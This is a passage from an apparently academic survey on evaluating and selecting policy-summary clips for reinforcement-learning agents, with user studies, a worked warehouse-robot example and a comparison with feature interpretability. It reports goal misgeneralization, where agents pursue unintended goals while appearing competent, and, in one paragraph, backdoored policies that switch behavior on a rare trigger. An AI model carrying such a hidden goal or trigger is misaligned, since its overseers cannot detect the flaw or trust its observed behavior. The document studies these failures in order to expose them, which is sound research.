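In the two Ms. Pac-Man experiments by Amir and Amir, viewers' confidence often did not rise and fall with their accuracy, which limits its use as a simpler measure. Participants rated their confidence in each choice of agent from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but their confidence did not differ. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, they were more confident than with HIGHLIGHTS on both the hardest and the easiest pairs of agents, but significantly more accurate only on the hardest.

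Confidence sometimes matched accuracy. In the first experiment, people were more accurate and more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips on two of the three pairs. But the opening clips were a very poor summary, and confidence was less useful for comparing better ones. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the manager with two clips, who sees no sign that the robot behaves differently at junctions.

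Later studies found similar gaps between people's opinions and their performance. In the DISAGREEMENTS experiments, Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between the two kinds of summary, even where accuracy differed greatly. People preferred the written summaries of Admoni and colleagues to videos, but were not significantly better at identifying agents with them.

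Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating power pellets and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each, choosing the agent's goal from these four. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time. In the table, a confident answer is one that the participant marked "confident" or "very confident".

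| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers that were confident | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Text naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

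People felt they understood the text naming the next action almost as well as the video, but with the text they did little better than guessing, and their confident answers were no more accurate than the rest. Confidence was a better sign of accuracy with the video, where "very confident" answers were right 60 percent of the time and "unconfident" ones 31 percent.

The video is the closest of the four to a policy summary, so its success is encouraging. But the program picked each video to match the situation in the question, while a summary has to prepare viewers for situations its examples were not picked to match. The study also shows that people can answer correctly from a single clue. The chart of expected rewards worked best for the agent trying to lose a life, which people identified 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people only needed to notice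 a minus sign.

Gyevnar and Towers still recommend asking for subjective ratings, because people are unlikely to use explanations they dislike. Comparing the ratings with accuracy can also reveal when a summary has made people confidently wrong, which may be worse than having no summary.

### Language models as substitute viewers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as substitute viewers. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a model to write explanations of agents' policies using feedback from other language models. Both human and model evaluators found that these explanations allowed more accurate predictions of the agents' decisions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, also used human and model evaluators. In a separate study, people predicted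 an agent's future actions more accurately with the group's explanations.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, examine when a model could stand in for people. They argue that the model doesn't need to match people's scores, as long as it ranks the explanations in the same order. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with explanations i and j, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

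|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Suppose people predict the warehouse robot's actions correctly 60 percent of the time with clips chosen by importance and 52 percent with random clips. If a model scores 85 and 80 percent, it overestimates people's scores by 25 and 28 points. These errors differ by 3 points, less than the 8-point gap between people's scores, so the model still ranks the summaries correctly. If the model scored 87 percent with random clips, the errors would differ by 10 points and it would rank the random clips higher.

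Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies, none of them about policy summaries. In one of the original studies, healthcare professionals used one of three displays to improve a model's training data. For 12 of the 14 models, the ranking of the displays correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. Three displays can be ranked in six ways, three of which correlate positively with the human ranking, so a random ranking would do so half the time.

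Kenny and colleagues also assume that the explanations are of clearly different types, and they warn that rankings become fragile when explanations overlap or people's scores are close. Both problems are likely when comparing selection rules for summaries, since importance-based and random summaries are both sets of clips and may share some. They present their method as a supplement to user testing.

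A model may also predict correctly without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had misclassified half the test cases, so a model that always gave the true answer would match its outputs 50 percent of the time. On several datasets, a model that saw only the task description and the category names matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. Adding explanations usually helped only a little. The researchers suspect the models mostly solved the classification task themselves, but did not establish that the explanations went unused.

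Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1" created another shortcut. The most successful explanation revealed only which category each label stood for, not how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

The same problem could arise with the warehouse robot. A language model would probably predict that the robot stops for people before seeing any clips, because well-designed robots do. A correct prediction about this robot therefore wouldn't show whether the model had used the clips. Testing that would require a robot that drives on, since the model would get that robot wrong if it relied only on its expectations. Human viewers have expectations of this kind too.

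### What a sound test needs

Testing with people is still uncommon. Towers and colleagues note that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included user studies. A test of whether viewers understand a policy needs at least three things that many studies lack.

A prediction test should use held-out states, which do not appear in the summary, so that viewers can't answer from memory. Choosing these states at random from the recordings isn't enough. The warehouse robot spends 70 percent of its steps driving forward in corridors, so someone who had seen no clips could score 70 percent by always predicting that it would drive forward. If the test included one state of each kind, the same person would score 25 percent. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for common and rare situations.

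The test also needs a group that watches random clips. Gyevnar and Towers recommend another group that gets no explanation, to show how well people can guess without one. Suppose viewers predict 50 percent of actions correctly without clips, 60 percent with random clips and 62 percent with clips chosen by importance. Then 10 points of the 12-point gain would come from watching any clips of the robot, and only 2 from the selection rule. The random and importance-based summaries should each be drawn from several independent sets of recordings, so that one lucky clip doesn't decide the result.

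Finally, the test should include agents whose faults do not appear in the clips. Suppose Robot C stops for people just as Robot A does, but cuts corners at junctions and damages shelves. If each summary has only two clips, both of the robot near people, the two summaries could look identical. If 80 percent of viewers then say that each robot is safe at junctions, 80 percent are right about Robot A and 20 percent are right about Robot C. Average accuracy is 50 percent, as it would be for any other share of viewers, so it doesn't measure how well they understand the robots' behavior at junctions. The test can still measure whether viewers realize that they can't judge this behavior from the clips. The best answer is that they can't tell, and viewers who report being 90 percent sure are overconfident by 40 points.

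The Pong group whose set lacked a critical state came close to taking this test. Their set showed the policy returning one kind of shot but omitted balls approaching from above, which the policy would probably miss. They could have noticed the gap, but they did not rate the policy significantly less trustworthy than one with a complete set.

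## How selection distorts the picture of behavior the agent did show

A summary can mislead a viewer even when the simulation pool contains all the behavior they need to see. Lage and colleagues showed that this can happen when the selection method was designed for a different kind of viewer. Other problems can affect any viewer. Choosing clips by importance hides how often things happen, favors extreme moments and relies on the agent's own estimates. Any small set of clips can also be unrepresentative by chance.

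### Missing frequencies

Suppose a summary has two clips, chosen by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. One shows the warehouse robot with a person in its path, and the other shows it at the top of the stairs. These situations fill the summary but make up only 10 percent of the robot's steps. The stairs take up half the summary but only 2 percent of the steps, so they are 25 times as prominent in the summary as in the recordings. A manager who takes the clips as typical may conclude that the robot is in constant danger and pay someone to watch it all day.

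Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes justified a choice by a single event. They therefore recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, so that viewers don't give such an event too much or too little weight.

A caption on each clip could do this, but the comparison depends on whether the captions give steps or encounters. The robot spends four times as many steps with a person in its path as at the stairs. But if an encounter with a person lasts two steps on average and a visit to the stairs lasts one, the robot meets people only twice as often as it reaches the stairs (four times and twice in every 100 steps). The captions should give the number of encounters if the viewer wants to know how often the robot will need attention.

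The caption also has to give the share of the robot's encounters with people that end the way the clip shows. Suppose the clip shows the robot stopping half a meter from a person, which it does in only one encounter out of 100. If the caption gives only the number of people the robot meets, viewers may think it stops that close every time.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on the agent's overall performance and a short description of what the clips are meant to convey. They warn that viewers may extrapolate beyond what they see, and that their participants may have started with fixed ideas about how a normal Frogger player behaves. For the warehouse robot, the share of deliveries completed without an accident would give the manager a baseline. But Sequeira and Gervasio, Amir and Amir, and Huber and colleagues all hid the game score so that participants had to judge the agents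 by their behavior. Their results therefore show how people interpret clips without a performance figure, which a real user could easily have.

### Extreme moments and gaps between clips

The bias toward extreme behavior that Milani and colleagues criticize affects both which kinds of situations enter the summary and which examples represent each kind.

Suppose the gap between the best and worst actions is 17.5 when the robot stops at its usual distance of two meters from a person, and 18.5 when it stops half a meter away. In 50,000 recorded steps, the robot meets about 2,000 people and stops late for about 20 of them. A program that picks clips of the five states with the largest gaps would show only late stops, and the viewer would conclude that the robot always brakes at the last moment. Recording more behavior makes the problem worse. With only 100 encounters, there would be about one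 late stop to pick, and the other four clips would show ordinary stops.

One remedy is to use importance only to choose the kind of situation, then show a typical example. Huang and colleagues sorted the highest-scoring states into clusters but showed the most critical state from each. Showing the state with the middle score instead would give the viewer an ordinary stop but hide the late stops, which matter to anyone who works near the robot. A designer with room for two clips could show an ordinary stop and a late one, and state how often each happens.

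Milani and colleagues also objected that the clips may be far apart in time. A Ms. Pac-Man summary drawn from 50 games, for example, may take its five clips from five different games.

A single continuous sequence avoids these gaps. In the Frogger study by Sequeira and Gervasio, the sequence from a bad state to a good one could last up to 80 steps, about as long as four of the study's ordinary clips. Viewers of these sequences ranked the three agents well, but misjudged how far the over-cautious agent could get. Their judgments scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the agent's record) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch), compared with 0.48 for viewers who saw only bad states. The sequences may have misled viewers because they had to end in a good state, while the agent lost 70 percent of its lives by running out of moves.

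Another approach is to show where in the task each clip occurs. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, whose method Saulières includes among policy summaries, identify *landmarks*, conditions the agent must meet on the way to its goal. They draw the possible transitions between landmarks as a graph. For the warehouse robot, the landmarks might be picking up a box, leaving the storage area and reaching the loading dock. If each clip were marked on such a graph, a viewer could tell whether a late stop happened among the shelves or near the dock.

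### Importance scored by a mistaken agent

The usual importance scores depend on the agent's own action values, which may be wrong. Suppose Robot D has learned that all three actions at the top of the stairs are worth 6.0. Its importance score for this state is 6.0 − 6.0 = 0, lower than the 0.3 for an open corridor. When actions tie, Robot D takes the first one on its list, which is driving forward, so the recordings show it going over the edge. A summary of its highest-scoring states would leave out these falls, and the manager would never see them. Robot A, which turns away safely, gives the stairs a score of 16, so its summary would probably show the manager that it handles them well.

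Changing the formula doesn't help. The gap between the two best actions is also zero, and so is the gap between the best action and the average. If the robot chose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value, the entropy at the stairs would be 1.10, the highest possible for three actions, which would make the stairs the least critical state.

The opposite error can also occur when an agent gives an arbitrarily low value to an action it has rarely tried. If a robot had never tried stopping in a corridor and valued stopping there at −20, the corridor would score 29 and could fill the summary. Comparing the two best actions, as Huber and colleagues did, avoids such false alarms but can't reveal a danger that the agent doesn't recognize.

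In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, participants significantly preferred the method's clips to random ones only for the best-trained agent. Inaccurate action values may also help explain this result. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents had less accurate values, which would have made their scores a poorer guide to useful clips. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the best agent had more skills to show.

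Amir and Amir propose combining the scores of several agents. The table shows the result for Robots A and D, assuming that Robot D is wrong only about the stairs.

| State | Robot D's score | Robot A's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Junction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Person in path | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Top of stairs | 0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |

The stairs now rank second, so a summary showing one clip of each of the top two states would include them. But if nine robots out of ten shared Robot D's mistake, the average for the stairs would be only 1.6 and the junction would take their place. Using the highest score instead of the average would keep the stairs at 16, but then a single robot that wrongly rated stopping in corridors as very bad would put the corridor first.

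When agents are combined, their values may also be on different scales. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's values in DISAGREEMENTS, which makes the numbers comparable but doesn't correct errors in them. Combining agents may not correct these errors either, because agents trained with the same method and reward may well make the same mistakes.

Another agent's values also assume that the other agent will choose all later actions. Robot A's value for turning at the stairs depends on Robot A's later behavior, but Robot D might turn away from one staircase and fall down the next. A designer could instead measure what happens to Robot D by returning the simulator to the top of the stairs for each action, making the robot take that action, and then letting it follow its own policy. Suppose 20 runs per action give average rewards of −10 for driving forward, 5 for turning and 1 for stopping. The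 measured importance is 15, although Robot D's own estimate is zero.

Doing this for all 50,000 recorded steps would take 3 million runs. Testing ten examples of each of the four kinds of state would take only 2,400 runs, but the program would then need a way to recognize the four kinds. Pouget and colleagues' ranking method also measures outcomes, but it compares the agent's action only with a default action.

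Another check takes less work because it uses the existing recordings. A program could rank states by the difference between the reward the robot expected and the reward it later collected. Robot D expected 6 at the stairs and received −10, so its falls would rank at the top. This check finds only mistakes that had consequences in the recordings. If Robot D's list began with turning, it would turn away safely, and the check would miss that it had not learned that the stairs were dangerous.

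### Clips that mislead by accident

A few clips can also give a wrong impression by accident, even if the agent's values are accurate. This seems to have happened in three of the experiments described earlier. Clips from the start of the game made Amir and Amir's best Ms. Pac-Man agent look reckless, apparently because it took more risks then. Amitai and Amir's expert Frogger agent looked indecisive, probably because one clip showed the frog leaping back and forth between logs. In their driving experiment, the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane of the screen, which was the right-hand lane that another agent preferred.

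DISAGREEMENTS summaries had a similar problem. In some clips, the agent trained to drive fast with a clear road ahead was in an empty lane, so it drove faster than the other agent and seemed less concerned about keeping its distance. Showing both agents in the same traffic didn't prevent this misunderstanding.

Such coincidences are more likely than they seem. If a driving agent spends 40 percent of its time in the right-hand lane, five independently chosen clips have about a 1 percent chance of all showing it there. But viewers might also notice patterns in its speed, its distance from other cars or its lane changes. With 60 such patterns, each with an independent 1 percent chance of appearing by accident, the chance of at least one appearing is about 45 percent.

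A designer can check for unrepresentative clips by recording the agent again with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in a simulation, and making a new summary each time. If the frog hesitates on the logs in one summary out of ten, the clip was probably unrepresentative. If it hesitates in nine, the agent may have a habit of hesitating, or the selection rule may favor such moments. The recordings have to differ for this test to work. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man is deterministic, so Huber and colleagues made the agent wait a random number of steps, up to 30, before it could act.

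They also spread several random summaries across participants, which protects a study's average result from one unusual summary. But a user who has to rely on an agent needs to know whether their own summary is unusual.

Repeating the selection can't expose a bias that affects every summary. If the best Ms. Pac-Man agent always takes risks early in the game, clips from the opening will make it look reckless whatever the seed. Comparing the summary with the whole pool would reveal this. A program could calculate that the driving agent is in the right-hand lane in all five clips but in only 40 percent of its recorded steps. The designer could then replace some of the clips or state the true percentage. This works only for features the designer thinks to compare.

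The prediction score of Menkes and colleagues is a more general check. A program trained only on clips of the driving agent in the right-hand lane would probably predict its behavior poorly in other lanes, so the summary would score badly. But a score that counts every step equally is a weak test of rare behavior. If a summary of the warehouse robot led to a wrong prediction at every visit to the stairs, prediction accuracy would fall by only two percentage points.

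### Whether random clips are safer

Random selection doesn't favor extreme moments or depend on the agent's values. It also preserves frequency, but only on average over many summaries. The warehouse robot spends 2 percent of its time on the stairs, so about one in ten summaries of five random steps includes them. In those summaries, the stairs make up at least 20 percent of the examples. The other summaries omit them, so no viewer sees the stairs in the right proportion.

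Longer clips help. Five random clips of 40 steps each contain 200 steps, with about four visits to the stairs on average and roughly a 98 percent chance of at least one. They would also show how much of its time the robot spends in corridors. But the robot stops late for a person only about once in 2,500 steps, so the same five clips would have an 8 percent chance of showing it. A viewer would need more than 40 clips of this length for an even chance. Random clips can be a good guide to routine behavior and fairly uncommon situations, but they usually miss the rarest and most serious ones.

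In the Ms. Pac-Man studies by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues, viewers generally judged agents more accurately from importance-based clips than from random ones. Their tasks were to choose the better player or identify what mattered to an agent. Nobody asked them how often the agent was in danger, and they might well have answered that question more accurately from random clips.

A designer can combine random clips, labeled as ordinary behavior, with important ones, labeled with how often they occur. Viewers judged agents' relative abilities well from Frogger summaries that similarly mixed frequent and infrequent states. Those summaries had no labels, so the study doesn't show whether labels would help people tell routine behavior from exceptional behavior.

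## Behavior in states the summary could not have included

Changing the selection rule can correct many distortions in a summary, but it can't add a situation that is missing from the simulation pool. Recording more runs fixes this if the designer recorded too few, but not if the simulator never produces the situation.

### How much a pool of runs can establish

Suppose one in 200 of the robot's simulated deliveries ends in an accident, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs contain no accident is 0.995ⁿ. For 50 runs, the number of games from which Amir and Amir drew their Ms. Pac-Man clips, that chance is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. When the runs contain no accident, no selection rule can include one in the summary.

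The designer can use the 50 runs without an accident to estimate how high the true accident rate could plausibly be. If the rate is p, the chance of 50 such runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent. The usual 95 percent upper bound is therefore about one accident in every 17 deliveries.

| Runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-200 failure | Upper bound on the rate if no failure occurs |
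|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 0.15% |

These figures assume independent runs. If the simulator and the agent are both deterministic and every run starts in the same state, all 50 runs will be identical.

The bound also applies only to the simulated conditions. Suppose the simulator has no wet floors, but the real floor is wet during a fifth of deliveries, and the robot skids into a shelf in half of those. Its accident rate is then at least 10 percent, above the 5.8 percent bound, even though the designer calculated the bound correctly. A caption such as "no accidents in 600 simulated deliveries, all on dry floors" would give the viewer the number of runs and the conditions they covered.

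### Different goals that look the same in training

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

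A summary of the training runs would have shown the agent collecting one coin after another. An agent that was trying to reach the wall, or one that just kept moving right, could have produced the same clips. The viewer can't tell which goal the agent has, just as someone watching the warehouse robot avoid carpet couldn't work out the exact penalty it assigned to carpet.

Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the last two goals by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimated each state's value gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A selection rule that relied on these estimates would have ranked states by a goal the agent's movements did not follow.

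Later work has confirmed the result and examined when it occurs. It depends in large part on how often training includes situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level could handle coins anywhere.

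A few such situations are not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied three simple maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in around 10 percent of the training mazes. A second game needed a similar share of mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, while in the third, 1 percent was enough. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes, a pool of 50 recorded runs has about a 60 percent chance of containing no such maze. In that case, the agent may have learned the wrong goal without any recorded run showing it.

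The goal can also change when a designer retrains the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze and then gave them a choice between an object with the right color and one with the right shape. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed could have different preferences. A summary of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how its retrained replacement will behave in unfamiliar situations, even if both do equally well in training.

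These preferences are not random, however. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Some agents were trained in one stage, and others in two stages with different targets. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and used its choices in some of the pairs to score each object. With these scores, they could correctly predict, for about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

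Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model could predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages. This suggests that a viewer could benefit from knowing what an agent was trained on as well as seeing what it did. But they used one kind of network and one random seed per agent. Shape also influenced their agents more than color, whereas a maze agent in Langosco and colleagues' study usually chose the object with the right color.

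Even clips of the revealing situation can mislead viewers who look only at whether the agent succeeds. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level got the coin in 59 percent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The extra successes may have come only from avoiding hazards better. Five random clips of the first agent would show it getting the coin about three times on average, so a viewer would have to notice whether it ever went out of its way for the coin.

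An attacker who interferes with training can also deliberately create hidden behavior. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes policies that act almost normally until a particular trigger appears, then switch to behavior the attacker chose. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) considers triggers made of conditions that fit the environment but very rarely occur naturally, so ordinary simulations would probably never include them.

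### Leading the agent to unfamiliar states

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to widen the pool before choosing clips. Their method uses a second policy, the *exploratory policy*, to take the agent to places it would not normally go:

1. The agent runs in its training environment, and the program pauses it at a random moment.
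2. The exploratory policy takes control for a fixed number of steps and moves to an unfamiliar state.
3. The agent takes over again and continues to the end of the run.
4. The viewer watches what the agent does from the unfamiliar state onward.

Frost and colleagues call the states where the agent takes over again *counterfactual states*, because they show what the agent would do if it reached them. The exploratory policy uses only valid actions, so all of these states are reachable in the training environment. Starting the simulator from arbitrary states would not guarantee this.

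Ideally, the states in which the agent takes over would follow the same distribution as its starting states in use. The clips would then be a representative sample of its behavior in use, provided that actions have the same effects as in training. Designers rarely know this distribution, so the default is to visit all reachable states equally often. A designer who expects only small changes could limit the search to states near the familiar ones.

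The method works better for some changes than for others. Frost and colleagues consider five kinds of change, which the table illustrates with the warehouse robot.

| Change after training | Warehouse example | Are the clips likely to help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts in a new but reachable place | The robot starts in a distant aisle | Yes |
| The agent starts in a place it could not reach in training | The robot starts in a room that was locked | No |
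| The layout changes slightly | Someone removes a shelf | Yes, if the robot perceives its surroundings much as before |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | The whole floor is slippery | No |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | One patch of floor is slippery | They can show what the robot does after a skid, but not that it will skid |

Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind, using a simple grid with four connected rooms. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each one ten clips. One group saw random clips of the agent starting in its usual room. A second group saw clips that also started there but contained the agent's ten most critical states, judged by entropy. A third saw the agent continue from ten counterfactual states. Each participant then answered ten questions about the agent in unfamiliar places.

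In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually failed and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. The other two showed a policy that always succeeded and another that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given state.

| Clips | Correct video | Correct prediction of success or failure |
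|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

Counterfactual clips led to significantly better answers in the first task, which had ten participants per group. But participants who saw them were right only 36 percent of the time, barely better than the one in three expected from guessing. The other two groups did much worse than guessing, so their clips probably misled them. Those clips never showed the room used in the test, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. The counterfactual clips seem to have corrected this assumption without teaching people much about what the agent would do instead.

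The differences in the second task were not significant, with 17 to 21 participants per group. Frost and colleagues tested people on two agents that could each succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 75 percent of the time, more often than any of the three groups.

The study also leaves open whether the method would work in a complex environment. Frost and colleagues programmed the exploratory policy by hand to pick any reachable state and go there, which was possible because the grid was small. In a realistic simulator, the policy would have to learn to explore. Ten clips spread evenly over a whole warehouse might also include few situations the robot will actually encounter.

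### Generating images of new states

A program can also create unfamiliar states directly. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a neural network for about four hours on 10,000 frames of an agent's behavior. The network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and turn the list back into an image. The training gave extra weight to the parts of the image that influenced the agent most, because the network otherwise tended to lose small but crucial details, such as the ball in Pong.

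The program then searches for a list x that minimizes

E(x) = T(x) + α · R(x)

T measures how far the agent's response to the image is from what the user asked for. R increases as x moves away from the kind of list the network learned to use, and α sets the weight of R. The user can ask, for example, for images in which the agent expects a low reward from every action, or in which it rates one action very good and another very bad. The second request uses the same gap between action values as HIGHLIGHTS, but applies it to invented states.

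In the submarine game Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated images in which the agent would give a high value to each action in turn. Many images showed a nearly empty oxygen tank, whichever action they chose, although surfacing was the only sensible choice. They suspected that the agent had not learned that it needed to surface. When they ran the agent again, suffocation was its main cause of death. They acknowledge that someone could have found this flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but a handful of generated images made it much easier to find.

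Another experiment used a simulated car that had trained only with careful pedestrians. The researchers used an image network to generate situations in which the car predicted a low reward. The images showed other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When the researchers added distracted pedestrians who walked into the road, the car ran them over. The images alone could not have established this fault, because the network had learned from recordings with careful pedestrians and may have been unable to draw someone stepping in front of the car.

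In 73 percent of the generated images, more than a fifth of the pixels differed substantially from the closest training image, so the network does not simply copy its training data. But a new image may show an impossible situation, and the network may lose details the agent needs. When Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play from reconstructed images instead of the originals, the Pong agent still scored 14 points, but a Q*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31. An image also shows only one moment, so seeing what the agent would do next requires recreating the situation in a simulator.

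### Sampling environments that produce a chosen behavior

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, keep the simulator but vary the environments in it. The user specifies a behavior that a program can measure, such as how far a robot strays from a straight line, and describes how likely each environment is in use. The program then looks for environments that are likely and also produce the behavior. It gives each environment t and resulting trajectory τ a weight proportional to

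p(match | t, τ) · p(τ | t) · π(t)

The first term increases as the trajectory gets closer to the requested behavior. The second is the probability that the robot takes this trajectory in this environment, and the third is the probability of the environment.

Suppose a manager wants to see when the warehouse robot swerves. On 8 percent of deliveries, a person steps in front of the robot and it swerves moderately, which gives a match of 0.3. On 0.1 percent of deliveries, a box falls in front of it and it swerves violently, which gives a match of 1. Multiplying frequency by match gives weights of 0.024 and 0.001, so 96 percent of the samples would show people. If the program instead ranked a very large pool of runs by the size of the swerve, the top clips would all show falling boxes.

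The program usually can't calculate these weights for every possible environment, so it samples environments using an algorithm called Metropolis-Hastings. At each step, it makes a random change to the current environment, runs the robot in the changed environment and compares the two weights. In the simplest case, it always accepts a change that raises the weight, and it accepts one that halves the weight half of the time. Over many steps, it visits each environment in proportion to its weight. Several thousand samples were typically enough, but a user who wants to study a different behavior has to run the sampling again.

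Zhou and colleagues used the method to find problems in several robot controllers. In one task, a robot had to cross an area full of obstacles. They looked for cases in which it took a nearly straight path, and found that a controller trained on demonstrations mostly passed obstacles on the left. In another task, a table-mounted robot arm had to reach targets under either side of a T-shaped divider. One controller often failed, so they looked for its most successful attempts. All of these were for targets on the left, which suggested that the arm needed more room to get around the divider. Making the controller keep the arm farther from the divider greatly improved its performance.

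Unlike a search of existing recordings, this method can find behavior that is absent from them. But the user still has to think of the behavior and include the relevant environments, since an environment with zero probability can never appear.

### What each method would miss

| Method | Are the situations possible? | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory policy | Yes, in the training simulator | Building a policy that reaches varied states | Changes to the environment itself |
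| Generated images | Not always | Training an image network and checking its images in a simulator | What happens next, and details the network loses |
| Sampled environments | Yes, if the simulator is realistic | Thousands of runs for each behavior | Behaviors and conditions the user doesn't specify |

None of these methods would reliably have exposed the CoinRun agent's goal. An exploratory policy could take the agent to other parts of a training level, but the coin would still be at the end and the agent would still run toward it. An image network trained on those levels would be unlikely to draw the coin anywhere else. RoCUS could find levels where the agent finished without the coin, but only if the user had allowed the coin's position to vary.

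With random changes to the levels, a designer might not need to think of moving the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that repeatedly edits mazes and keeps those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This method could prevent goal misgeneralization when the edits could separate the true goal from the misleading one, even if the original mazes never separated them. A designer could use similar edits after training to find clips for a summary. For CoinRun, the clips would probably include some of the agent running past the coin.

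Such a search depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In one of the three maze games, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, poor estimates made the method do worse than standard training. Edits can also change only what the simulator represents, so they might put a person or a shelf in a new place in the warehouse, but they could not make the floor wet unless the simulator included wet floors.

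## The same selection problem in examples chosen to explain neurons and features

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use a few examples to explain behavior across many inputs. To find out what one neuron responds to, they run a large collection of texts or images through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. Inputs chosen to show what a neuron responds to are called *dataset exemplars*.

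The same method works for *features*, patterns of activity that can involve many neurons. Researchers often find them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent one layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder may contain more than 100,000 features, too many for people to study one by one, so language models now write many of the descriptions.

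*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the standard procedure for explaining visual features. The procedure scores each image by combining the feature's activity across all parts of the image, then gives the k highest-scoring images to a language model, which describes the feature. It can also hide the parts of each image where the feature is inactive, or overlay a heatmap of the feature's activity.

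| Stage | Policy summary | Examples for a neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Recorded runs | A collection of texts or images |
| Score | Often state importance | Activation |
| Budget | k clips | k inputs |
| Presentation | Video with some context | Text with the activating words marked, or images with heatmaps |
| Generalization | The viewer predicts actions in other states | A person or language model predicts activation on other inputs |

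Ranking examples by activation favors extremes, as ranking them by importance does, and neither method can select examples that are missing from the pool. *FADE* (2025) reports that the texts used to describe one large set of features left out some concepts, such as "new line", which led to gaps in the descriptions. Similarly, if a simulator has no wet floors, a policy summary drawn from it can't show how the agent behaves on them.

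### One neuron with several apparent meanings

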